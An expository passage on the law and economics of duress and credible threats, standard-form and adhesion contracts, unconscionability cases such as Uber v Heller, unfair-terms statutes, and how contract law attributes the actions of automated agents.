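The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful to make and leaves the recipient no acceptable alternative to agreeing. A surgeon who offers to remove a gangrenous leg for the usual fee leaves the patient no acceptable alternative but does nothing wrong, so the patient's consent is valid. Someone who threatens to spread a rumour that nobody would believe acts wrongly, but the victim can ignore him. These two conditions closely match the legal requirements of illegitimate pressure and no reasonable alternative. They also share the law's main difficulty, which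 is that we need to know what people owe each other before we can tell which proposals are wrongful.

### The case for enforcing deals made under threat

In *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) try to avoid that moral judgment. They argue that a court should ask only whether the threat was credible and, if it was, enforce the resulting deal, however coercive the threat.

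Their model concerns a seller that has agreed to deliver something at a fixed price and then finds that its costs have risen. It uses five quantities, to which one can give the following values:

- p = 100, the price in the original contract
- v = 200, what the thing is worth to the buyer
- C = 150, what it now costs the seller to deliver
- D_S = 40, what the seller would lose by breaking the contract, mainly in damages
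- D_B = 30, what the buyer would end up with if the seller broke it

If the law worked perfectly, the seller would pay and the buyer would receive v − p = 100, the whole profit she expected. In practice both figures are usually lower. Litigation is slow and expensive, buyers settle for less than they are owed, and courts leave out losses that are speculative or hard to foresee. The seller may also have too little money to pay the full award. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar give the example of a seller with 1,100 that faces an even chance of owing 500 or 1,500. The average award is 1,000, but the seller will pay only 800 on average, because it can't pay more than 1,100.

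The seller's threat to break the contract is credible if C − p > D_S. Here the seller would lose 50 by delivering at the old price and 40 by breaking the contract, so it would break the contract. The seller will accept any new price above C − D_S = 110, because it then loses less than 40. The buyer will accept any price below v − D_B = 170, because she then keeps more than the 30 she could get from a lawsuit. A deal is possible because 170 is more than 110. In general, a deal is possible if v − C > D_B − D_S, and here the left side is 50 and the right side is −10.

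Suppose the two agree on 140. The buyer comes out 60 ahead, instead of the 30 she would get if the seller broke the contract, and the seller loses 10 instead of 40. Suppose also that the law lets the buyer take delivery and then recover the extra 40 on grounds of duress. A seller that foresees this will expect to lose 50 by delivering, so it will break the contract. The buyer then ends up with 30, half of what she would have had if courts enforced the deal. She would rather pay 100, but the seller will not deliver at that price.

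Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think that judges make this mistake when they ask whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. A buyer with a good alternative would have refused to pay more, so nearly every buyer who gave in lacked one. Their main example is *Kelsey-Hayes v Galtaco* (1990). A brake-parts maker that was losing money told a customer it would close unless the customer paid 30% more, and a month later it demanded another 30%. The customer agreed both times, then refused to pay the increases. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar say the court sided with the customer because an interruption in supply would have left the customer unable to serve the big carmakers. But the seller's board had already decided to shut the business down, and it closed once the contract ended. If the seller had foreseen the ruling, it would probably have closed earlier and left the customer without parts.

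A seller's threat to break the contract at a price of 100 may be credible even if its threat to refuse anything below 170 is not. In the example, the seller would deliver for 111, because it would lose 39 by delivering and 40 by breaching. A court could therefore cap the new price anywhere above 110 and the seller would still deliver, but if the court misjudged the seller's costs and set the cap at 105, the seller would breach. The buyer might be able to protect herself without a court-imposed cap. If she makes a legally enforceable promise to pay 111, the seller does better by delivering, so its threat to breach is no longer credible. This defence fails if the seller has already bound itself to refuse anything below 170. Precommitment therefore lets even a seller whose costs have really risen demand much more than the rise justifies.

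The buyer also may not know the seller's costs. Suppose she can name the new price but cannot tell whether the seller's cost has risen to 150 or stayed at 80, in which case the threat is empty. If she offers about 110, the seller will deliver either way, and she pays 10 more than the contract price. If she offers nothing extra, she risks losing 70, the difference between her profit of 100 under the contract and the 30 she would get after a breach. She should therefore pay whenever the chance of a real cost increase is above one in seven. Sellers whose costs have not risen can exploit this by bluffing.

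Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar want courts to check that the threat was credible before enforcing a deal made under threat. The buyer can then agree to any demand and sue later if the seller was bluffing, and a seller that expects this has no reason to bluff. Suppose courts fail to recognise one in five genuine cost increases. Honest sellers will then ask for an extra 12.50 instead of 10 to cover the risk, but the same deals will take place. Courts do more damage if they sometimes believe bluffers, because bluffing then becomes profitable and some buyers will refuse even genuine demands. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar still think that an imperfect credibility test would be better than voiding every deal in which the buyer had no alternative.

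### When the seller has manufactured its credibility

In *Credible Coercion* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar extend their argument from contracts to coercion in general. They still hold that letting the victim undo the deal helps if the threat was not credible, but add that it can also help if it deters people from making credible threats. This deterrence matters most when the threatener, unlike the seller whose costs rose by themselves, had to do something to make its threat credible, since it might not have bothered if it had nothing to gain.

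People who make threats often need to commit in advance to carrying them out. The model in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) shows that someone who cannot commit cannot extract money with a threat that would leave them worse off if they carried it out.

Suppose the seller's cost has risen only to 130. It would lose 30 by delivering at the old price and 40 by breaking the contract, so its threat is not credible. If it deliberately wastes another 15, its cost becomes 145 and the threat becomes credible. If it then obtains a price of 160, it makes a profit of 15 instead of a loss of 30. The seller could instead take on debts that creditors can collect before the buyer collects her damages. If this reduces D_S from 40 to 25, the threat is credible without a further rise in costs.

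Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that such spending is wasteful and weakens the case for their rule. Their main remedy is for courts to refuse to enforce a deal when they can verify that the seller manipulated its credibility. The parties can also write a contract that pays the seller its actual costs plus a margin. The seller then gains nothing by raising its costs, but the buyer bears the risk of genuine cost increases. Neglect is harder to police. A seller might fail to find a second source of materials, or let a labour dispute drag on, because a crisis would give it an excuse to renegotiate. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect this to be less common than it sounds, since the seller also bears some of the resulting cost.

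Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, argue that the victim of a threat should be able to cancel a commitment that resulted from investments the threatener made solely to transfer wealth to itself. This applies even if those investments made the threat fully credible. Economists call such efforts rent-seeking because they use up resources to take a larger share of existing wealth without creating any more. A seller that spends 15 to make its own deliveries more expensive is a clear example.

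Applied strictly, the rule would make almost all haggling wrongful. A buyer who refuses to pay $8 for something worth $10 to her, hoping to get it for $7, is also trying to shift wealth. In *Duress as Rent-Seeking*, Seidenfeld and Mungan therefore make an exception for a party that refuses a beneficial offer during contract negotiations. They argue that negotiation is the most efficient way for two parties to find out whether a deal would create any surplus. They also disagree with Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who would treat a threat as wrongful if the threatener exploits a monopoly position that it created through harmful conduct. Seidenfeld and Mungan would allow some threats even by a party that caused the victim's difficulties.

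The legal scholar Shawn Bayern thinks that courts could not apply the rent-seeking test. *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress* (Bayern 2015) discusses a homeowner who tells a neighbour that he will plant trees in his front yard unless the neighbour pays him not to. Under the test, the neighbour has to pay if the homeowner likes trees but can cancel the agreement if he doesn't. A court has no reliable way to find out whether he does, and almost anyone could plausibly claim to like trees. A homeowner who enjoyed annoying his neighbour would also pass the test, because he would get some benefit from planting the trees.

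Bayern also argues that the test would upset rights that the law has good reason to keep simple. Someone with a valid claim that would cost more to litigate than it is worth could no longer threaten to sue, and a union could not threaten to strike. But the exception for negotiation would protect a seller who charges an extremely high price for water during a hurricane, because the seller is only refusing to make a contract. Bayern thinks victims in such cases may need more protection than the law now gives. His objection about the difficulty of proof is weaker where a seller has paid for a commitment device with no other use, because the court then does not have to guess what the seller enjoys.

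### What would have happened without the threat

*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) proposes judging a threat by what the threatener would have done if it had been unable to make any threat. This test requires neither a moral baseline nor a calculation of the threatener's costs. If the threatener would have taken the threatened action anyway, it has given an "uncontrived warning", and a court should normally enforce the resulting deal. Otherwise the threat is contrived, and a court should set the deal aside if carrying out the threat would have left the victim significantly worse off. Elhauge applies the test only to threats of otherwise lawful action, since courts already have grounds to condemn threats of violence or fraud.

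The salmon fishermen in Alaska made a contrived threat under this test, because they had no reason to give up a season's wages and pay for their own trip home except to get a raise. Elhauge contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which another company in Alaska had offered them $90 and they were too poor to pay damages for leaving. They would then have left even if they could not ask for more, so telling their employer that they would stay for $100 would have given it a chance to keep them.

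The threatened action need not break a contract. In *Wolf v Marlton* (1959), a couple who had agreed to buy a house in a new development decided to divorce. They told the developer that unless it cancelled the contract and returned their deposit, they would complete the purchase and resell to a buyer chosen to lower the value of its other houses. They had the right to resell to anyone, but the court held that it would be wrongful to choose a buyer purely to hurt the developer. The couple might have sold to such a buyer anyway if he had made the highest bid, but Elhauge argues that the threat was still contrived because they threatened to make such a sale certain.

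His general proof compares three outcomes: the original contract (O), the modified contract (M) and the threatened action (T). The victim prefers O to M and M to T, or the threat would not be both necessary and effective. The threatener likes M best, since it would not otherwise ask for it. All that remains is whether the threatener prefers T to O. The seller from the earlier example prefers T when its cost is 150, but not when its cost is 130:

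| Outcome | Buyer | Seller, if its cost is 150 | Seller, if its cost is 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract at 100 | 100 | −50 | −30 |
| Modified contract at 140 | 60 | −10 | 10 |
| Seller breaks the contract | 30 | −40 | −40 |

A seller whose cost is 150 would break the contract if it could not warn the buyer, so the warning lets both sides avoid an outcome they dislike. But if the cost is 130, a seller that could not threaten would deliver at a price of 100. A law that makes the threat unprofitable therefore gives the buyer what she was originally promised.

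Elhauge argues that sellers, too, are better off if the law deters contrived threats. A buyer who fears one will pay less for the original contract or invest less in a project that depends on it. The canning company, for example, had spent $150,000 on its cannery in Alaska, which made the fishermen's labour more valuable. A party that wants a change that increases the total gain can pay for it. If a change is worth 50 to the seller and costs the buyer 20, the seller can offer her 30 and needs no threat. A contrived threat that fails also does harm, because the threatener may carry it out, and even an empty one wastes time and causes conflict.

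Elhauge points out that banning such threats in the original contract would not work, because the weak legal remedies that let a seller threaten to break the contract would also let it break the ban. The parties can also agree at any time to change a clause that prohibits changes, and the victim of a threat would agree. Only a court can take away the reward for making the threat, by refusing to enforce the new terms.

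### How a threat can be both contrived and credible

A threat can be contrived even if the threatener would certainly carry it out. In the simplest case, a seller withholds deliveries one day at a time. The seller loses little each day and the buyer loses a great deal, so both expect the buyer to give in soon, and the seller keeps withholding them even though a permanent refusal would be unprofitable. A person may also carry out a threat to protect his reputation, or because he would be ashamed to back down. Some people cultivate a bad temper to make their threats believable. Elhauge therefore thinks courts are right to ask for an objective reason for a threatened breach and not to accept anger as a reason, although this will sometimes be unfair to people who are truly angry.

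A threat can work even when the victim thinks the threatener is unlikely to act. Most people would sign a contract to avoid a 1% chance that a gunman will shoot. The threatener can also take on commitments, debts or costs that make it more likely to act. A binding line of code is one such commitment. If its owner wrote it only to extract a better price, the code makes the threat more credible but no less contrived.

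Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would make an exception for deliberate manipulation, but they would enforce a deal that a seller obtained by withholding deliveries day by day, as long as its threat to continue was credible. Elhauge objects that this rewards sellers for starting to withhold. He also thinks the credibility test is circular when reputation is involved, because the rule courts choose determines whether the threat is credible. Suppose a seller would break a contract only because a tough reputation will bring it better terms from later buyers. If courts enforce those terms, the reputation is valuable and the threat is credible, which supports enforcement. If they refuse, the reputation is worthless and the threat is empty, which supports refusal.

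This objection is strong, but it depends on the rule deterring sellers. A seller that has never heard of the rule, or expects the buyer not to sue, will make the contrived threat anyway. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's question then becomes relevant again. If the prospect of a lawsuit would lead the seller to carry out the threat, the buyer in that case may have been better off with a binding deal, even if the rule protects later buyers.

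### Elhauge's quarrel with the moral baseline

Elhauge's test resembles Nozick's, since both compare the threat with what would otherwise have happened. But Elhauge objects that Nozick never defines what is "morally required", so people who think it is always wrong to break a contract would count every threat to do so as coercive, even one from a seller that needs a higher price to avoid imminent bankruptcy.

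Elhauge also argues that the moral baseline can do harm. It changes the result only when the threatener was going to act immorally anyway, because otherwise the predicted baseline already condemns the threat. If the law discourages the threatener from giving a warning in such a case, the immoral act takes place and the victim loses the chance to pay to prevent it. Elhauge would increase the penalty for the act itself. Where the law does not do so, perhaps because a broader rule would also deter good conduct, he sees no benefit in refusing to enforce a deal that prevents the act.

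Elhauge's test can show whether a threat made the victim's position worse, but not whether that position was already unjust, which Nozick's moral baseline captures. In the slave case, the owner was going to beat the slave anyway, so by the logic of the no-threat test he has given an uncontrived warning. Elhauge can reply that a beating is an unlawful act and so falls outside his theory. But slavery was legal in many places, and Nozick's judgment that the owner is making a threat does not depend on local law.

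Elhauge also objects that Nozick sometimes uses the victim's expectations before the threat as the baseline. Since nearly everyone expects the other side to keep its contracts, this baseline would make even an honest warning from a failing supplier a threat. Nozick also permits a contrived threat if the victim prefers the resulting deal to the expected course of events. Elhauge considers this exception unnecessary, because a person who really prefers the deal would accept it without a threat.

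Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings has a different weakness for this purpose, because it depends on the speaker's interests just before speaking. A seller that first binds itself to pay a large penalty if it sells below 170 has an interest in refusing lower offers by the time it speaks, so on this definition it gives only a warning. Elhauge instead asks whether the seller would have accepted the penalty clause if it could not have used it as a threat. Schelling, though, was studying which threats work and drew no conclusions about which ones a court should allow.

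### Buyers who have nowhere else to go

Elhauge regards an ordinary seller's refusal to sell below the market price as an uncontrived warning, because the seller would otherwise sell to someone else at that price. He says the same of a monopolist that charges everyone a monopoly price. He even defends the wartime loan of drachmas in *Batsakis v. Demotsis*. Cash was scarce in occupied Greece, lending it was risky, and the borrower offered no evidence that other lenders would have charged less. If the lender had expected a court to cancel the debt, he would probably have kept his money, and the borrower would have had nothing to live on.

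But when one buyer is cut off from the market, Elhauge treats a demand for more than the market price as contrived. He does so whether the seller caused the buyer's isolation, for example by promising to supply the goods until it was too late to look elsewhere, or was merely lucky. For example, a doctor who finds Bill Gates in the emergency room and demands $1 billion to save his life would have treated him at her usual rate if she had been unable to threaten to refuse.

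In these examples, the demand can be compared with a usual price. Where there is no market, another rule may supply one. In *Post v Jones* (1856), three whaling ships found a fourth stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter and bought its whale oil very cheaply at an "auction". The stranded ship had more oil than all three could carry, so they had no need to bid against one another. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Salvage law already set a default price that would have given the rescuers a good profit, so Elhauge considers their refusal to pay it contrived.

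He adds that if rescuers search for wrecks as a business and the default price does not cover the cost of searching, their demand for more is uncontrived, because they would not have been there without the prospect of charging more. So the right baseline is not always the price at which a seller could profitably serve a buyer who is already in trouble.

The test fails when neither side has a market price to fall back on. A tenant may value its current premises more than any other business would, because its customers know the address. Suppose the landlord could get 100 from anyone else and the tenant would pay up to 200. The landlord's insistence on more than 100 could be called a contrived threat, since it would accept 100 if it could not hold out. But the tenant's insistence on paying less than 200 is equally contrived, since it would pay 200 if it could not hold out. Elhauge concedes that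 the test "is not helpful" here. He would enforce whatever the two agree on, because a deal leaves both better off.

### A software lock under each test

Suppose a supplier's software sells a standard machine part to all customers at 100. The part costs the supplier 60 to make and is worth 200 to one manufacturer. The supplier learns that the manufacturer's only other source has closed. It then sets the software to reject any order from this manufacturer below 160, and makes the rule impossible for anyone to change until after the manufacturer needs the part.

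If the supplier had already promised the part at 100, its threat would have been empty without the lock. With D_S at 40 as before, it would gain 40 by delivering and lose 40 by breaking the contract. It would prefer to break the contract only if it faced a penalty of more than 80 for delivering at the old price. A rule that nobody can change has the same effect as a very large penalty.

The results differ depending on whether the supplier had already promised the part and whether other customers buy the same part. They may also differ if the supplier made the part specially for this manufacturer and has no usual price for it:

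| Test | New sale of a standard part | Part already promised at 100 | New sale of a custom part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Threat, if the manufacturer could expect to pay 100 | Threat | Offer, unless the supplier owes it a lower price |
| Wertheimer | Coercive only if it is wrong to charge a captive buyer more | Coercive | Coercive only if it is wrong to charge a captive buyer more |
| Credibility alone | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
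| Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, with their exception for manipulation | Probably void | Void | Unclear |
| Seidenfeld and Mungan | Void, unless their exception for negotiation applies | Void | Void, unless their exception for negotiation applies |
| Elhauge | Void | Void | Enforce |

The tests agree most about the part that the supplier had already promised. Only a court that considered whether the threat was credible, but not what made it credible, would enforce the increase. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's argument that voiding the deal hurts the buyer does not apply here, because the supplier makes a profit at 100. If it expects to have to return the extra 60, it gains nothing by installing the lock and does best to deliver as promised. If its costs had really risen to 150, the same expectation would have led it to break the contract.

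If the supplier installs the lock anyway, the manufacturer's options depend on what the software checks. Software that checks only the price will deliver at 160 whatever a court may do later, so the manufacturer can pay, take the part and sue for the difference. A more cautious supplier could program the software to reject a buyer that protests, or to send the payment somewhere a court cannot reach. The manufacturer would then have a good legal claim but little chance of recovering the money.

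The theorists and much of the law disagree about the new sale of a standard part. An English court would probably enforce the price as a hard bargain. Elhauge would not, because the supplier's sales to other customers show that it would have sold at 100 if it had been unable to threaten. His answer would change if the other source's closure had let the supplier raise its price to 160 for everyone, because 160 would then be the market price. It would also change if the supplier had only one part left and another customer had offered 160 for it, because the supplier would then have sold it to that customer.

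Seidenfeld and Mungan's exception for negotiation makes their result less certain, since the supplier is turning down an offer it would profit from. But they justify the exception by the need to find out whether a deal creates any surplus, and this supplier already knows that it does. The lock only moves 60 from the manufacturer to the supplier and doesn't help them find a deal, so the reason for the exception doesn't seem to cover it.

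The date of the lock is useful evidence for all of these tests except credibility alone. A court may struggle to determine why a company let its costs rise, but a software record might show that the supplier added the rule an hour after it learned of the closure. A supplier could avoid leaving this evidence by writing a general rule in advance that charges more to any customer with no alternative. This would not change Elhauge's answer, because he asks what the supplier would have done without the power to threaten, not when it decided to use that power. Whether an agent could work that out during a negotiation is a separate problem.

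The custom part has no usual price to show what would have happened without the lock. If a court set the deal aside on the ground that the lock goes beyond ordinary haggling, in which either side can change its mind, it would have no price to put in its place. Any price between 60 and 200 would leave both companies better off than no sale. A's demand for $6 raises the same difficulty. The discount exists only if both firms order together, so no outside price shows how they would have divided it if neither could commit. Under Elhauge's test, the split would stand.

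## How the law treats standard terms that cannot be negotiated

The supplier in the last example fixed its price for one manufacturer, but most companies that refuse to negotiate write one set of terms for all their customers, such as the conditions of a train ticket, software licence or bank account. Lawyers call this a standard-form contract, or a contract of adhesion if the customer can only accept it or go without. The terms usually bind customers even if they could not change them and never read them.

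### Why most fixed terms bind

Standard forms save businesses the expense of negotiating. A wholesaler that spent twenty minutes discussing delivery terms with each of 10,000 customers would need over 3,000 hours of staff time and then have to keep track of 10,000 different contracts. With one form it can estimate its risks in advance, and customers who are bad at haggling get the same terms as everyone else. The form also limits what employees can concede. A sales clerk on commission might promise a full refund to close a sale, but the form states that the clerk has no power to do so. Similarly, Schelling's buyer cannot agree to pay more than $16,000, because his board has authorised only that much and cannot meet again.

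The US Supreme Court relied partly on these savings in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991). A couple from Washington State bought cruise tickets whose printed terms required passengers to sue in Florida. Mrs Shute was hurt in a fall on board and sued at home. The court enforced the clause although nobody had negotiated it. It thought that a cruise line had good reason to limit where passengers could sue, because they come from many places, and that passengers would share the savings through lower fares.

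Passengers get lower fares only if cruise lines compete, and that competition produces decent terms only if somebody compares them. The law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a minority of careful readers could be enough to protect everyone. If a seller can't tell who the readers are, it has to offer all its customers terms that the readers will accept. But a 2014 study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Boyack adds in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* that companies can make online terms longer and more complex at no cost, and that they profit from giving customers less time to reconsider.

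### Kessler and Rakoff

In "Contracts of Adhesion" (1943), the law professor Friedrich Kessler accepted that standard forms save money, but objected that strong companies use them on customers who often can't shop around, because the seller has a monopoly or all its competitors use the same clauses. Freedom of contract then allows a company to make rules for its customers much as a legislature would. Many of his examples came from insurance, where judges often helped the customer by stretching ordinary contract doctrine. Kessler wanted judges to admit that they were limiting freedom of contract, and to decide openly how much freedom each type of contract should allow.

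In 1983, Todd Rakoff argued that courts should presume the terms of an adhesion contract unenforceable, except for the few that customers bargain over or commonly compare when they shop, such as the price. A company could try to justify any of the other terms, which he called "invisible". If it failed, the court would apply whatever rule the law supplies when a contract does not address an issue. Rakoff agreed that forms help companies coordinate their departments and control their staff, but he did not think these internal needs gave a company authority over its customers.

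American courts have not adopted his presumption. It would make companies defend thousands of harmless clauses, and the law's default rules might suit neither side. Courts and legislatures have instead developed several narrower controls.

### Notice, assent and surprise

A court may first ask whether the term became part of the contract. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* explains that under the English rule for online sales, the seller must bring its terms sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the sale, but the buyer need not have read or understood them. Having the buyer tick a box is usually enough. In the American case of *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had clicked a button to download free software, and the only reference to the licence was further down the page, out of sight. The court refused to hold them to the licence's arbitration clause.

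English judges expect businesses to give customers clearer notice of harsher terms. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1989), an advertising agency borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a picture library and returned them two weeks late. The delivery note set a late fee of £5 per transparency per day, far above the usual rate, and the bill came to £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal allowed the library only a reasonable fee, because it had not pointed out such an unusual charge.

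Under section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a customer who signs a standard form generally accepts all of it, including terms he has not read. But a term is not part of the contract if the company has reason to believe that the customer would not have signed had he known it was there. According to the official comments, a court may infer this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, or if it defeats the main purpose of the deal. In 1975 the Iowa Supreme Court used an early draft of this rule to make an insurer pay a fertiliser company for a burglary. The policy covered only break-ins that left visible marks on the outside of the building, and the burglars had left marks only inside.

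The rule resembles an idea of Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the US Uniform Commercial Code. The Supreme Court of Canada quoted him at length in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). Llewellyn thought that customers specifically agree only to the few terms they discuss and give a "blanket assent" to the rest. That assent covers reasonable standard terms but not ones that undercut what the parties discussed.

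### Unconscionability and the furniture store

A court can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning too unfair. American courts usually look for both procedural unconscionability, a defect in how the parties came to agree, and substantive unconscionability, a defect in the terms themselves. The best-known case is *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

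Williams bought household goods from the store on instalments between 1957 and 1962. The printed contract spread each payment across everything she was still paying for, so she would own none of it until she had paid for all of it. In April 1962 she owed $164 and bought a stereo for $514.95, which raised her debt to about $679. If the store divided her payments in proportion to what she owed on each item, only about $40 of the next $164 would go towards the older goods. Without the clause, she could have paid them off with the same $164.

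She soon defaulted, and the store sued to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. By then she had paid about $1,400 towards purchases of $1,800. The store knew her circumstances, because the back of the stereo contract listed her social worker's name and her government income of $218 a month, on which she supported herself and seven children.

Two lower courts ruled for the store, although one strongly condemned its conduct. The D.C. Circuit held that the lower courts could have refused to enforce the contract. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other. A great inequality of bargaining power can remove meaningful choice, and the court also considered whether the customer had a reasonable chance to understand the terms. It did not decide whether Williams's contract was unconscionable,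 but sent the case back because the lower courts had made no findings on the question.

Judge Danaher dissented. He thought Williams had known where she stood, and that stores selling on credit to poor customers need pricing policies that cover the risk. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended the clause in 1975 on similar grounds. Used goods lose value quickly, so a stereo is poor security for its own price, and a store that cannot also claim the older goods may charge more or refuse credit. That gives stores a good reason to want the clause, but it does not show that Williams understood it, and the D.C. Circuit called the provision "rather obscure".

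Many American courts now judge unconscionability on a sliding scale, requiring less evidence of a defective process when a term is very harsh. In California, presenting a standard form as take-it-or-leave-it is enough to establish some procedural unconscionability, but the customer must still show that the term is unfair.

### Uber's arbitration clause

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To use it, he had to click "I agree" twice to accept a contract of about 14 pages. The contract required all disputes to go to mediation and then to arbitration in Amsterdam, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. It did not mention the fees to begin that process, which were about US$14,500.

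Heller earned C$400 to C$600 for a week of 40 to 50 hours, or C$20,800 to C$31,200 a year, before tax and expenses. The fees to start arbitration were roughly C$19,000 at the exchange rates of 2016, when he signed up. That equalled 32 to 48 weeks of his earnings, and he would also have had legal costs and lost wages. In 2017 he began a class action in Ontario, arguing that the drivers were employees with rights under the province's employment law. Uber asked the court to halt it in favour of arbitration.

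Seven of the nine judges held that the arbitration clause was unconscionable. Their test required an inequality of bargaining power, meaning that one party could not adequately protect its interests, and an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker. Uber argued that the test should also require the stronger party to have knowingly taken advantage of the weaker. The judges rejected this requirement because it could let a company escape the doctrine by never speaking to the people who sign its forms.

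The majority described two common situations that prove inequality, though it did not think a standard form does so by itself. A person in desperate need, such as the captain of a ship in distress, may accept almost anything, so a court should ask whether the stronger party has unduly enriched itself, for example by charging far more than the market price. When only one party can understand the terms, a court should ask whether they defeat the other party's reasonable expectations. Heller could not negotiate, and he had no reason to suspect that a mention of the Chamber's rules meant a bill of US$14,500.

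Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but thought the majority had expanded unconscionability without giving it clear limits. He would have relied on a narrower rule against contract terms that block access to justice.

Justice Côté dissented, arguing that people should be free to bind themselves to arbitration and that dense wording is far from enough to show unequal bargaining power. She feared that the decision could stifle the sharing economy, which depends on standard forms that people accept online. She also questioned comparing the fees with Heller's income, because Uber would face the same fees if it brought a claim, nobody knew how much Heller's own claim was worth, and the proposed class action sought C$400 million. She would have sent the dispute to arbitration on condition that Uber advance the filing fees.

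That condition would have solved Heller's immediate problem, but it would do much less for a driver with a C$500 complaint, who would probably give up before a judge could order Uber to pay. The fees also don't burden both sides equally, since Uber's app handles the drivers' payments and the company can take its share without suing anyone.

American law is more favourable to such clauses. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), a clause required restaurants and shops to arbitrate their claims individually, although the expert evidence would cost each of them far more than the $38,549 it could hope to win. The US Supreme Court enforced the clause but suggested that the result might differ if the fees for starting an arbitration were so high that nobody could use it, which was Heller's complaint.

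### Statutes that review fairness

Unconscionability usually requires the customer to show something wrong with the bargaining. Unfair-terms statutes give courts a broader power to review what the terms do:

| | EU Directive 93/13 (1993) | UK Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Australian Consumer Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Consumers | Consumers | Consumers and small businesses |
| Covers | Terms the parties did not individually negotiate | All terms, negotiated or not | Terms in standard-form contracts |
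| A term is unfair if | Contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment | Same test | It causes a significant imbalance and detriment, and the company does not reasonably need it |
| Exempts | Main subject matter and price, if in plain language | Main subject matter and price, if transparent and prominent | Main subject matter and upfront price |

A court may delete an unfair term and keep the rest of the contract if the rest can work without it. In Australia, a company can also face penalties for proposing an unfair term or relying on one.

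Australian courts presume that a contract is standard-form unless the company proves otherwise. Among other factors, they consider whether the other side was in effect "required either to accept or reject the terms" as presented. If so, the court is more likely to review the terms, but this does not by itself make them unfair.

In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's highest court said judges should apply the good-faith test by asking whether a company that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that he would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The UK Supreme Court used this test in *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), where a driver was charged £85 for overstaying the two free hours at a retail park by nearly an hour. Signs set out the charge, and the driver had no chance to negotiate it. The majority upheld it because a reasonable motorist would have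 agreed to it in return for free parking that other people could not occupy all day.

Regulators are still revising these rules. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consulted until March 2026 on new guidance to replace its advice on unfair terms, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Unfair contract terms in consumer contracts*. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the think tank CERRE expected the European Commission to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. The report discusses digital contracts, subscriptions and personalisation as areas for reform.

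### Why courts usually leave the price alone

All three statutes stop a court from striking out a clearly stated price for being too high. Customers notice and compare prices, so competition can keep them down. A judge also has no obvious way to determine the right price for a phone contract. If courts could revise the price, neither side would know what it had agreed to until a lawsuit ended.

It is not always clear what counts as the price. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court considered bank fees for unauthorised overdrafts. Many customers never paid these fees, but the income helped fund accounts that were otherwise free. The court held that the fees were part of the price of the whole package, so the regulator could not challenge them as excessive. Parliament later narrowed the exemption to prices that are prominent as well as clear.

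A's demand for $6 would probably fall within this exemption, because the division of the money is the main subject of the firms' deal. B's firm would have a better chance of challenging a clause that A attached to the split, such as one that let only A's firm cancel the joint order. Even then, B's firm would need a law that protects businesses, like Australia's, and A's terms would have to count as a standard form. Courts can in principle find the price itself unconscionable, but mainly when a person in great need has paid far more than the market rate.

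### When an AI agent accepts the terms

B's firm also cannot escape a contract just because no human saw it. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Every US state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act's official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machines. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, so a court can find them unconscionable.

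Section 10 of the Act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent undo the transaction if the software offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* therefore recommends safeguards such as confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size. But the official comments limit section 10 to human errors. If a buyer's own agent misunderstands a clause, the buyer will usually have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use.

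In 2024 the United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The action counts as that person's even if its result was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests that courts consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

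Countries that adopt the model law can add an optional article on unexpected actions by automated systems. Suppose B accepts a price of $4,000 for a $40 box of paper. Under the article, the wholesaler could not rely on the acceptance if B's firm could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler should have known that. The article would seldom help with a harsh standard term, because buyers can reasonably expect such terms. The model law leaves in place other rules about the consequences of an action, and a company cannot avoid a legal duty by saying that it used an automated system.

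Sellers that use agents have similar responsibilities. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of the business's worldwide turnover.

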